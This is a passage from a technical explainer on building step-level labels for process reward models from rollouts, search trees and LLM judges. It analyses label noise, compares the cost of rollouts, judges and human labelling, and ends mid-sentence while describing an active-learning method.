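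A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If p, the chance that a rollout succeeds, is 0.31, all eight rollouts still fail 5% of the time. With 64 rollouts, p would have to drop to 0.05 for all of them to fail that often.

Soft labels are at least unbiased, meaning that they average to p, so a PRM that sees many similar steps can learn the right value even if each label is rough. But it may memorise the individual labels, including their noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* therefore treats the label as a count, k successes out of N, instead of training the PRM to match k/N as if it were the true value.

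A count contains information that the fraction loses, because 4 out of 8 and 32 out of 64 give the same soft label although the second is far more precise. However, if r is the PRM's score, the log-likelihood of the count is, up to a constant:

k log r + (N − k) log(1 − r) = N × [ (k/N) log r + (1 − k/N) log(1 − r) ]

The bracket on the right is the negative of the usual soft-label cross-entropy, so both approaches have the same optimal score if every step has the same number of rollouts. Using counts makes a difference when N varies between steps, or when the PRM also has to predict how uncertain its score is.

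A soft label near 0.5 has less influence on training only while the PRM's own score is also near 0.5. The gradient at the PRM's output, before its conversion to a probability, is r − y, the PRM's score minus the label. If the PRM scores a step at 0.9, a label of 0.5 therefore moves the score more than a label of 1 does. A label of 0.5 can also be a precise estimate, as when 500 of 1,000 rollouts succeed. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trained a PRM on soft labels for about 200,000 solutions, argues instead that labels near 0.5 are uncertain and automatically have less influence.

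### Why more rollouts can make hard labels worse

A hard label is 0 only if all N rollouts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of a positive label is therefore:

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Step value p | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.999 |
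| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight rollouts, a step whose continuations fail nine times out of ten still has a 57% chance of getting a positive label. The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. A completer that guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so with eight rollouts a step has a 90% chance of getting a positive label, whatever it contains.

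More rollouts reduce false negatives for valid steps on hard problems. If p is 0.1, the chance of a false negative falls from 43% with 8 rollouts to 0.1% with 64. But if the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the same increase in rollouts raises the chance of a false positive from 34% to 96%. Because the completer samples its text at random, it has some chance of reaching the right answer from almost any step, and with enough rollouts almost every hard label becomes 1.

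Hard labels can therefore be most accurate with a small number of rollouts. Suppose 70% of steps are right, and the completer succeeds from right steps 60% of the time and from wrong steps 5% of the time. Hard labels are then correct for 71% of steps with one rollout, 93% with four, 90% with eight, 83% with 16 and 71% with 64. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their 160 steps. Accuracy fell as N rose above 4, and they also suspected that false positives were the cause. Their soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as N rose.

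Hard labels can be almost all positive. VisualPRM400K, a dataset of reasoning about images, has 16 rollouts for each of its 3.17 million steps. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.57% of the steps have a negative label and only 7.67% of the solutions contain both positive and negative steps. Even in the quarter of solutions with the lowest average success rates, 87% of the steps are positive.

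Li and colleagues argue that positive labels with very few successes behave like flipped negative labels. In their model of training, each label flips with probability η, and q is the probability that an ideal PRM would give to the step being right. The expected squared size of the gradient is then proportional to:

(1 − 4η) q(1 − q) + η

The first term is larger for the most informative steps, those on which the ideal PRM is unsure. It shrinks as η grows and vanishes at η = 0.25, where informative steps no longer produce larger gradients than uninformative ones. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, but real errors concentrate on steps with few successes, and the team treats the formula as an approximation.

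One remedy is to require more successes. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system that answers questions by retrieving documents, labels a step positive only if more than half of its rollouts succeed. With eight rollouts, a step with p = 0.1 would almost never pass. But a valid step with p = 0.3 would pass only 6% of the time, and more rollouts would push that rate towards zero. The stricter rule replaces false positives with false negatives on hard problems. *ReARTeR* also discards questions that the model always answers correctly and those that even a stronger model never answers correctly.

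The any-success rule also changes what a PRM learns. The PRM's score for a step of value p approaches the average label, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds. With eight rollouts, a step value of 0.3 becomes 0.94 and one of 0.9 becomes almost exactly 1, so the PRM gives the two steps nearly the same score.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, argue that in logical reasoning, leaving false positives aside, one correct continuation should be enough to count the steps so far as correct. Zhang and colleagues object that soft labels often give completely correct steps a value below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. Both groups treat the label as evidence of correctness. If the aim is to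 estimate value, the PRM should learn the difference between 0.3 and 0.9. Luo and colleagues themselves used soft labels for their main results.

### Estimates from a search tree

*Math-Shepherd* discards every rollout after checking its answer. Other methods store the rollouts in a tree, with the problem at the root and each possible next step as a branch. Solutions that begin with the same steps share a path until they diverge.

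Many of these methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous. Each round begins at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at every point the next step i with the highest value of:

X̄ᵢ + C √( log n / Tᵢ )

Here X̄ᵢ is the average success after step i, Tᵢ is the number of visits to that step, n is the number of visits to the point before it, and C is a constant. The first term is higher for steps with more success on average, and the second is higher for steps with fewer visits. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new step and runs a rollout from there. It then *backs up* the result by adding it to the record of every step on the path. *PROPA* (2025) applies this to visual reasoning and uses W/N as the reward for a step, where W is the step's total successes and N is its number of visits.

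This looks like a soft label, but the rollouts are no longer a fair sample of what the completer would do. Suppose that after a certain step, the completer chooses next step A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. It succeeds from A with probability 0.9 and from B with probability 0.1. The value under plain sampling is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

A search soon discovers that A is better. If it spends three-quarters of its visits there, the average it backs up is:

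0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Both numbers are for the same step and completer. The first estimates how often the completer succeeds by itself, and the second how often it succeeds with help from the search. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the average as an underestimate because they compare it with the best achievable value, which is 0.9 here. However, the average overestimates the value under plain sampling.

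Some methods score a step by the estimated value of its best next step instead of the average over next steps, which adds another error. If two next steps both have a true value of 0.5 and each gets eight rollouts, the higher of the two estimates averages about 0.60, because taking the maximum favors estimates that are high by chance. Dam and colleagues propose a *power mean*, an average whose exponent can be adjusted to give any value between the plain average and the maximum.

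With enough visits, the standard search concentrates on the best option, so in the example its average would approach 0.9. That guarantee applies to a fixed set of moves, as in Go, where a position has at most 361. A language model can write an unlimited number of next steps, so in practice the search finds only the best of the steps it has sampled.

A value from search is the right target for a PRM that will guide a similar search. It is less suitable for scoring ordinary samples, and it can be a worse indicator of whether a step is correct, because a better search finds more ways to recover from a wrong step.

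OmegaPRM, the method of Luo and colleagues, avoids this inflation even though it builds a tree. It estimates the value of each partial solution from eight rollouts that start there, and doesn't back up results from later steps. The search only decides which rollouts to examine next. Let MC(s) be the success rate at a partial solution s, and let r be a stored rollout from s. The priority of r, before a bonus for rarely visited places, is:

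Q(s, r) = 0.5^(1 − MC(s)) × 0.9^(length of r in tokens / 500)

A 250-token rollout has a priority of 0.80 if MC(s) is 0.75 and 0.56 if it is 0.25. The aim is to find wrong answers that start from points where the model usually succeeds, since these contain avoidable mistakes. A binary search then locates the first error. The labels still estimate value under plain sampling, but the dataset contains more avoidable mistakes than a random sample would.

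A learned value predictor can also replace rollouts. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) adds a small one to the policy and trains it on values from the search tree, on a scale from −1 to 1. The predictor starts with random weights and rates every step near 0, so its early estimates contain little information. Later rounds use the improved predictor, and any systematic error it has learned can carry over into the next set of labels.

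Beam search is a simpler method that keeps only the few highest-scoring partial solutions after each step. *MASPRM* (2025), a PRM for groups of cooperating models, ranks the possible next steps by predicted value. In *ReARTeR*, Sun and colleagues found that scores for early steps were less accurate, because so much of the solution is still open. Their beam search therefore looks ahead and corrects the score of step t using the score of the next step:

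rₜ ← rₜ + α (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)

With α = 0.5, a step's score rises from 0.6 to 0.75 if the step leads to one that scores 0.9. The lookahead stops when the scores stabilise or when it reaches a set limit. The correction doesn't involve checking a final answer, so the corrected score can only be as good as the PRM's scores for later steps. If a completer uses beam search to produce the rollouts for a label, the success rate measures the completer and the PRM together.

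Trees also allow comparisons between alternative next steps from the same point. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) turns the values of these steps into preferences, and *MASPRM* trains on similar pairs. Comparing them removes the effect of a problem's difficulty, since a value of 0.2 might be excellent when the alternatives have a value of 0.02.

A step shared by 16 solutions appears in training 16 times, so its reward is counted 16 times unless it is scaled down. *TreeRL* (2025), which trains a policy directly on rewards from a tree, divides the reward of a shared step by the square root of the number of solutions below it. Each of the 16 copies then has a quarter of the original reward, and together they add up to four times the original.

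### Labels based on the change a step makes

A step's value describes the whole solution so far, so it can be high after a poor step if the problem is easy, or low after a good step if much work remains. Some methods therefore reward the change in value from one step to the next. In the five-step example, step 3 would get 0 and step 4 would get −0.5, which identifies the likely error better than the hard labels did.

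Process Advantage Verifiers, which Setlur and colleagues introduced in 2024, combine the two ideas. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes them as adding the value of a step under the current policy to a term for how much the step improved a second, reference model's chances of solving the problem. A step can then receive a reward for progress even if the current policy rarely solves the problem.

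Differences are noisier than the values themselves, because the errors of both estimates add up. For two independent estimates with N rollouts each:

SE of the change = √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / N )

If both values are 0.5 and N is 8, the standard error of their difference is 0.25. A step that leaves the true value unchanged will still appear to raise or lower it by at least 0.25 about 45% of the time. The drop of 0.5 in the example is a little over twice its estimated standard error, so it probably reflects a real change, but many smaller changes would be hard to distinguish from noise.

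Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, measure change without running rollouts from each step. They first sample several complete solutions to a problem and sort the final answers into a correct set C and a wrong set W. After each step of the solution they want to label, they calculate how likely the model would be to write each of these answers immediately. If Iᵢ(y) is the log-probability of answer y after step i, the margin in favour of the correct answers is:

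NetInfoᵢ = max Iᵢ(y) over y in C − max Iᵢ(y) over y in W

The net information gain is NetInfoᵢ − NetInfo₀, where NetInfo₀ is the margin before any reasoning. A step gets a label of 1 if its gain exceeds a threshold.

A simpler version tracks only the probability of the reference answer. Royer and colleagues found that it works reasonably well for short answers but poorly for long ones such as computer programs, where one wrong token can ruin an otherwise correct answer. Reasoning that leads to a nearly correct program can also raise the probability of the correct one. Subtracting the probability of the best wrong answer corrects for this, and using several correct answers allows for different ways to write the same solution.

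Despite its name, the method measures the change in margin since the start, rather than since the previous step. Suppose the margin is −1.2 at the start, 3.0 after step 3 and 0.5 after step 4. Step 4 lowers the margin by 2.5, which makes the correct answer about twelve times less likely relative to the wrong one. But the margin is still 1.7 above its starting value, so with a threshold of 1, step 4 gets a positive label.

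The quantity also differs from step value, because the model must answer at once. A good opening step in a long proof may greatly improve the model's chances of finishing but hardly change its immediate guess. Royer and colleagues chose separate thresholds for mathematics, Python and SQL, each time picking the one whose step labels, multiplied together, best predicted whether the final answer was right. They excluded the last step because it contains the answer. Choosing thresholds this way ties the labels to final answers, as rollouts do, and requires no human judgment of individual steps.

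## Why rollout labels are wrong even with many samples

More rollouts make a soft label more precise, but what it measures more precisely is the completer's success rate. For anyone who reads the label as a judgment of correctness, the remaining gap is a bias, and extra sampling doesn't reduce it. Let c be 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, and let V be the step's value. The expected squared error of a soft label based on k successes in N rollouts is:

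E[(k/N − c)²] = V(1 − V)/N + (V − c)²

Suppose a step is wrong, so its label should be 0, but the completer still reaches the correct answer 40% of the time. The variance of the estimated label is 0.03 with eight rollouts and almost zero with a thousand, but the squared bias stays at 0.16. Hard labels, which are 1 if any rollout succeeds, are worse because with enough rollouts they become 1 for every step from which the completer can succeed. Xie and colleagues found a large gap between rollout labels and human labels at every sampling budget they tried.

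### How a wrong step leads to a right answer

The most obvious reason is that a completer can correct a wrong step and still reach the right answer, which gives the step a positive label. In an example from *Athena*, two perfect squares differ by 133, and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The solution so far correctly writes (x + y)(x − y) = 133 but then claims that 133 = 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this claim, gets fractions for x and y, and answers 529/4. A strong one uses the fact that x and y must be whole numbers, replaces the false factoring with the factor pairs 133 × 1 and 19 × 7, and reaches the right answer, 205, so only the strong completer gives the false step a positive label.

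The program checks only the final answer, so a rollout can count as a success despite an error in the reasoning. The rollout may repair the error, which a reader can see in its text. It may also reach the right answer by a lucky guess, which is harder to spot. *Athena* turned multiple-choice questions into open ones to discourage guessing. An error can also go uncorrected and do no harm, as with the "2 days in a day" in the mask problem, or two sign errors can cancel.

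Some methods can label wrong steps as correct without running a rollout. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, label every step of a right-answer solution as correct. In wrong-answer solutions, they use rollouts to test the steps where the model's uncertainty rises most, then label everything before the chosen step as correct. That step need not be the first error, so earlier mistakes can also get positive labels. To test the effect of flawed solutions with right answers, Jia and colleagues substituted them for a growing share of the right-answer solutions in their training data. ProcessBench F1 tended to fall as the share grew, although they describe their method as robust.

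### What a stronger completer changes

False negatives occur when the completer can't finish the problem from a valid step. A stronger completer reaches the correct answer more often from valid steps, but also from wrong ones. Suppose a weak completer succeeds 10% of the time from valid steps and 1% of the time from wrong ones. With eight rollouts, hard labels, which accept a step if any rollout succeeds, reject 43% of the valid steps and accept 8% of the wrong ones. If a strong completer's rates are 90% and 50%, its labels reject almost no valid steps but accept 99.6% of the wrong ones.

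Xie and colleagues' comparison with PRM800K shows this exchange, though it takes some arithmetic to see it. Accuracy alone hides it, because the larger completers did no better than the small ones. But Xie and colleagues also report an F1 score for each completer, and accuracy and F1 together determine how many right and wrong steps got the correct label. The F1 has to refer to finding wrong steps. Otherwise their later correction, which can only turn positive labels into negative ones, would have increased the number of right steps labelled right. As shares of all steps in the test set, the results for four of the completers are:

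| Completer | Wrong steps labelled wrong | Right steps labelled right | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40% | 26% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 34% | 32% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21% | 40% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 22% | 41% | 63.1% |

The smallest model catches nearly twice as many wrong steps as the largest, but it also rejects many more valid ones. Size is only a rough guide to strength here, because only the first two of the four models specialise in mathematics.

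In *Athena*'s check on 50 PRM800K problems, by contrast, the stronger completer was more accurate, possibly because of the mix of steps. Most labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. If that was also true of *Athena*'s sample, there were more chances for false negatives than for false positives, which favours a strong completer. Xie and colleagues' test set had a more even mix of correct and incorrect steps.

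To reduce label errors, *Athena* keeps only the steps that a weak and a strong completer label the same way. The labels on these steps were 94.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% and 83.4% for the completers separately. These figures imply that the completers agreed on about 70% of all steps and were both wrong on about 4%. Two completers with unrelated errors would both be wrong about as often, so the filter doesn't need them to make opposite mistakes. It still keeps a wrong label when both completers recover from a mistaken step and therefore label it correct.

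### Discarding rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues try to stop rollouts that correct a step from counting as successes for it. An LLM judge reads each successful rollout, and if a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The judge only has to notice a correction, which should be easier than checking the mathematics.

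With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, this raised the labels' F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 and their accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. By the same arithmetic as before, the labels correctly rejected an additional 13% or so of the steps in the test set, but wrongly rejected an additional 6% or so. Roughly a third of the changed labels had therefore been right before the change, so Xie and colleagues' description of the method as a high-precision filter seems generous. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, these figures improved to about 14% and 4%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had fewer false positives to begin with, F1 rose by only 3.3 points with the smaller judge.

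The correction can't fix false negatives, because a failed rollout isn't enough to tell whether the step or the completer was at fault. For these, Xie and colleagues use the PRM to revise its own training labels. They train it on the corrected labels and compare its score for each step with the label. Where the two differ by more than 0.3, they replace the label with the score, then train again. They repeat this for two more rounds, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1.

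They tested both stages on 128,000 solutions, with about a million steps in total, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer and eight rollouts per step. The PRM trained on the raw labels averaged an F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench. Correcting the labels raised this to 44.3, and iterative relabelling raised it to 57.4. All three PRMs started from the same base model and used the same solutions, so this is unusually direct evidence that biased labels harm the PRM, although the third also had more rounds of training.

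The justification for relabelling is less convincing than the result. Xie and colleagues argue that little noise remains after the first correction, so a large disagreement probably means the label is wrong. Yet the corrected labels from this completer still matched the human ones only 69.3% of the time. Relabelling may work anyway because many label errors are inconsistent, with similar steps getting different labels, and the PRM learns the more common one. But if the completer nearly always repairs a certain kind of mistake, the PRM will learn to score it as correct, in agreement with the false labels.

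In one of the paper's examples, a solution looks for the prime factors of 10101 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, while the PRM trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6. In another example, a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10 scored 40.3 with raw labels and 90.6 with corrected ones. The correction never turns a negative label into a positive one, so it can't have directly caused this increase, and two examples are weak evidence about why the method works.

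### When the labels place the error too early or too late

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied which kinds of labelling error occur on which problems. It ran four completers on the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions, with eight rollouts per step, and compared the first step from which every rollout failed with the first error experts had marked. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning. The paper calls a completer's success rate on a problem its *self-confidence*, though this measures ability, not the model's stated confidence.

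Labels that put the error too early came mostly from problems with low self-confidence, where the completer often fails even after a valid start. The source of labels that put it too late depended more on the model. They were concentrated on problems with high self-confidence for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which can solve such problems even after a mistake, but were spread more evenly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Among solutions with misplaced errors on high-confidence problems, Ding and colleagues found that the predicted location was usually close to the true one and more often too late than too early.

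Overall, the labels were more accurate when self-confidence was high. This may be partly because more of the solutions to easier problems are flawless, and a completer that nearly always succeeds will label those correctly even if it can't detect errors. Ding and colleagues recommend matching the completer to the difficulty of the problems. A very capable model can solve an easy problem after almost any mistake, while a weak model will almost always fail an olympiad problem even when the steps so far are correct.

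They use self-confidence both to choose the training data and to adjust the labels. On problems where it is high, they accept right-answer solutions as flawless and spend rollouts only on wrong-answer ones. If a step comes at most two steps before the predicted error, its label becomes:

y = min(soft label / self-confidence, 1)

Earlier steps keep their hard labels. In the five-step solution from the previous section, the rollouts succeeded 6, 5, 5, 1 and 0 times out of 8, so the hard labels were 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. With a self-confidence of 0.75, the new labels are 1, 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0, which show the sharp drop at step 4. Dividing by self-confidence also makes labels from different completers more comparable, because a step gets a label of 1 from both weak and strong completers if the chance of success after it is the same as at the start of the solution.

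Ding and colleagues use ProcessBench as a stand-in for their training data and estimate that the method reduces the share of noisy samples from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of this reduction comes from leaving out the hard problems.

*SCAN* reports a rise in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1 as its headline result. The 19.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a prompted judge, before any PRM training, so the rise is weak evidence of the value of cleaner labels. The paper has a better test, which compares two PRMs that each trained on 100,000 samples and also learned from QwQ-32B's judgments. The PRM with ordinary rollout labels scored 52.5, and the one with *SCAN* labels scored 60.8.

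Even the best *SCAN* model accepted only 47.8% of the error-free solutions to OlympiadBench's difficult problems, whereas a PRM trained from the same base model on PRM800K accepted 87.3%. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes a right answer comes from right steps, so it doesn't correct false positives in which wrong steps lead to a right answer.

### Positive labels with few successes

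A positive label can rest on a single success or on many, and the count is a clue to its reliability. Li and colleagues study this for PRMs that assess reasoning about images. They assume that V varies between steps according to a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k successes in N rollouts, the updated distribution of V is Beta(a + k, b + N − k). They call a positive label unreliable if V is below a threshold τ, which has the probability:

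η(k) = P(V < τ | k successes)

The probability that a positive label is unreliable falls as the number of successful rollouts, k, rises. If all values of V are equally likely beforehand and τ is 0.25, this probability with 16 rollouts is 95% after one success, 43% after four and 1% after eight.

An unreliable label in this sense belongs to a low-value step, which may still be valid if the problem is hard. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that many of these steps are valid. When they required two successful rollouts for a positive label instead of one, the PRM's F1 on VisualProcessBench, a set of image problems with human step labels, fell from 65.1 to 64.3. Requiring three lowered it to 63.0. The pattern was the same with a second base model.

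Selecting whole solutions worked better than relabelling steps. Li and colleagues favoured solutions that contained both positive and negative labels and whose positive steps had high average success rates. Trained on the best tenth of the data by these criteria, the PRM scored 65.5, slightly higher than with all the data. A quarter of the data selected only for high success rates gave 62.8, lower than the 63.4 from a random quarter. Positive labels with few successes are the least reliable, but removing them also removes many hard problems.

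### A dataset that needed few corrections

One audit found fewer errors. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM for writing software tests. Each test needs an input that makes a faulty program fail and a prediction of the correct output. When people reviewed 450 step labels, they changed 46, or 10.2%.

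Several features of the task and the procedure favour good labels. A rollout counts as a success only if running the test shows that it exposes the bug and that the predicted output is right, which is hard to achieve by luck. Gan and colleagues also dropped tasks that their model solved in all or none of eight attempts, which is close to Ding and colleagues' recommendation to match difficulty to ability. Finally, Gan and colleagues label most steps by relative progress. A step is positive if the success rate after it is at least 90% of the rate before it, so a step that lowers the rate by more than that is not labelled positive even if the rate remains high.

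DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged every step, so these labels did not come from rollouts alone. Gan and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on all its steps. Just 23,100 of 55,200 solutions passed. Each of the others contained at least one disagreement, so the two sources disagreed on at least 19% of all steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the 450 reviewed labels had passed this filter. The reviewers also corrected existing labels instead of labeling the steps blind, which tends to reduce disagreement. The 10.2% is best read as the error rate of a filtered procedure on a task with a strict automatic check, and can't be compared directly with the 33.5% to 39% of labels that Xie and colleagues found to be wrong before correction.

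### When step value is the right target

All these error rates count a label as wrong when it misstates whether the step is correct. Xie and colleagues defend this by arguing that a step's validity is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't depend on which model continues it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* instead treats the probability of success as the quantity to learn, so only sampling error counts as noise.

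Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, argue that a search for solutions needs both quantities. Their model is the A* algorithm, which finds short routes by adding the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. They score a partial solution as:

f = g + βh

Here g combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, h is the estimated value, and β sets the balance between them. The earlier problem x² − 4x − 21 = 0 shows why h is useful. Rewriting the equation as x² = 4x + 21 and completing the square are equally valid, so we can't choose between them by correctness, but completing the square brings us much closer to an answer.

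Chen and colleagues trained one model to output both correctness and value, using DeepSeek-V3's judgments as correctness labels. On PRMBench, a model trained only for correctness detected errors better in early steps, and one trained only for value did better in later steps. The combined model beat both throughout. When it guided a beam search on MATH problems, it scored 3.8 points higher than the correctness-only model. Some of that gain might come just from combining two imperfect scores.

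The kind of label mattered less for choosing among finished solutions. In Chen and colleagues' best-of-N tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the correctness model and a *Math-Shepherd* model both averaged 66.3%, and the combined model averaged 68.3%. Similarly, Ding and colleagues' best PRM tied with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training data also used an LLM judge, at 70.1% in best-of-8, although theirs scored 59.1 on ProcessBench and the Qwen model scored 73.5.

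Value is therefore a legitimate target when the aim is to reach a right answer, either by choosing which partial solution to continue or by choosing among complete ones. It is the wrong target for showing a student the first mistake or checking a proof, because the reasoning itself has to be sound. In reinforcement learning, value can help identify which steps contributed to success, and some rewards use the change in value for this purpose. But using value itself as the reward does little to penalize mistakes that the policy can repair later.

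Even in a search, a step's value has to reflect how well the model that will continue the solution can finish it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the targets for a value function usually come from the current policy's rollouts and change as the policy changes, whereas a rollout-based PRM typically learns once from a fixed dataset. The *Math-Shepherd* labels, for example, reflect what LLemma-7B could finish, so a PRM trained on them may steer a stronger policy away from hard but promising steps.

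## What a label costs and how the cost is cut

A team that wants labels suited to a new policy has to make new ones, and the resources needed depend heavily on the method. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 60 tokens each.

### The price of one solution

In a ten-step solution, a rollout that starts after step 1 generates nine more steps, one that starts after step 2 generates eight, and so on, for a total of 45. With eight rollouts from every step and 60 tokens per step, the completer generates 8 × 45 × 60 = 21,600 tokens.

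An LLM judge reads the 600 tokens once and writes one critique. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that QwQ-32B's critiques averaged 1,920 tokens, on solutions averaging 8.8 steps and 625 tokens. The rollouts therefore generate about 11 times as many tokens as the critique.

We can convert this into money using the prices of one expensive model and one cheap one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* lists $0.15 and $0.60 outside peak hours, and twice that at peak times.

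| Labelling method | Tokens generated | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts from every step | 21,600 | 1.3 cents | 86 cents |
| One critique by a judge | 1,920 | 0.12 cents | 8.2 cents |

The rollout prices exclude the cost of reading the earlier steps, which adds at most 25%, and much less if the provider caches repeated text. All four prices would be higher for models that reason at length before they answer.

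When the same model fills both roles, judging is far cheaper than running rollouts. A stronger judge makes fewer errors, but a stronger completer doesn't always produce better labels, so a team might pair an expensive judge with a cheap completer. A critique by Fable 5.2, for example, costs about six times as much as a full set of rollouts by V4.1 Flash. A team labeling a fixed dataset can also wait for off-peak hours or use batch processing, which Anthropic's rate card for the previous generation of models listed at half price.

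Lightman and colleagues did not publish what PRM800K's labellers earned. At their limit of about 30 seconds per step, a ten-step solution would take up to five minutes, and the roughly 1.09 million labels up to 9,000 hours. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people earned £9 (about $12) an hour for an easier job, labelling whether TikTok comments were hate speech. At that wage, labelling a ten-step solution would cost up to $1. People who can check competition mathematics would probably cost more, and quality control such as PRM800K's also takes researchers' time.

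Even at $1, a human label costs about 12 times as much as a critique by Fable 5.2 and 800 times as much as one by V4.1 Flash. Test sets cost even more to label. ProcessBench used at least three experts per solution and discarded many solutions, so it needed more than four readings for every solution it kept.

### How the cost grows

For T steps of ℓ tokens and N rollouts per step, the completer generates:

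N × ℓ × T(T − 1)/2 tokens

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost, because there are twice as many starting points and each continuation is twice as long on average. A judge's cost grows roughly in proportion to length if it writes about the same amount on each step. The table assumes steps of 60 tokens and critiques that grow in proportion:

| Steps | Rollout tokens | Rollouts, V4.1 Flash | Judge, V4.1 Flash | Judge, Fable 5.2 |
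|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21,600 | $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.08 |
| 100 | 2.4 million | $1.43 | $0.01 | $0.82 |
| 500 | 59.9 million | $36 | $0.06 | $4.08 |

Cheap rollouts cost less than an expensive judge at ten steps but more at 100. A 30,000-token reasoning trace, the last row of the table, would be a poor candidate for rollouts from every step. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem with tree search, where a single training example can take up to 20 million tokens and cost hundreds of dollars. Twenty million tokens from V4.1 Flash would now cost $12, which is still a lot for one example.

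The quadratic growth disappears if the number of pieces stays fixed. Luo and colleagues aimed to divide each solution into about 16 pieces, regardless of line breaks, because they suspected that a PRM doesn't need steps with clean boundaries. Longer solutions then have longer pieces, so the labels locate errors less precisely.

The time a person needs to label a solution depends more on its difficulty than on its length. A person can check twenty lines of arithmetic faster than one subtle claim about prime numbers. PRM800K's time limit reduced this labour. Harder problems also cost more to label with a model judge, because it writes more about them.

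To run rollouts from the middle of an agent task, a team must also restore the environment, such as a website or a file system, to its state at that point. Eight rollouts after every action of a 30-action task would require 232 restored copies and about 3,480 further actions. At two seconds per action, that is nearly two hours of machine time for one trajectory. A team cannot restore the state when a real person is part of the environment, as in the tutoring conversations of Shen and colleagues.

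A judge model can label a trajectory from its record alone. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash annotated trajectories from ALFWorld, a simulated household, with one call per trajectory and a typical prompt of about 7,000 tokens. Annotation cost about 20 cents for a batch of 128 trajectories, or about $40 for a training run of 200 batches.

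### Choosing what to label

When labels are expensive and solutions are cheap, it makes sense to generate many solutions and label only the most useful ones. This strategy, called *active learning*, is why PRM800K consists mainly of solutions that reached a wrong answer but were scored highly by the PRM at the time. Each of these solutions contains at least one bad step that the PRM failed to detect.

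Testing this strategy with human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues simulated it. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They filled 80% of the training set with the most convincing wrong answers and 20% with the most convincing of the remaining solutions. They then used their large PRM in place of people to label the chosen solutions, and trained new small PRMs on those labels. They compared how fast best-of-500 accuracy rose with the amount of data, and estimated that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions.

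The estimate is for one simulated setup, in which a PRM did the labelling and there was no human error. The gain also seemed to shrink when the team selected 200 of the 1,000 solutions, possibly because that selection was less varied. Retraining the selector during the process was unstable and produced no improvement, and the team could not find out why. They did retrain the PRM between the ten rounds of real data collection, but the simulation doesn't show whether this helped.

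Selecting by wrong answers has a blind spot, because flawed solutions that reach the right answer rarely qualify. Duan and colleagues instead select by the PRM's uncertainty, without using the final answer. Their method, ActPRM, gives a PRM several small classifiers on top of the same language model, each with different starting weights. For every step, let μ be the average of their scores and σ the standard deviation. In the chosen configuration, a solution goes to the judge if, at any step up to the first predicted error, either of these holds:

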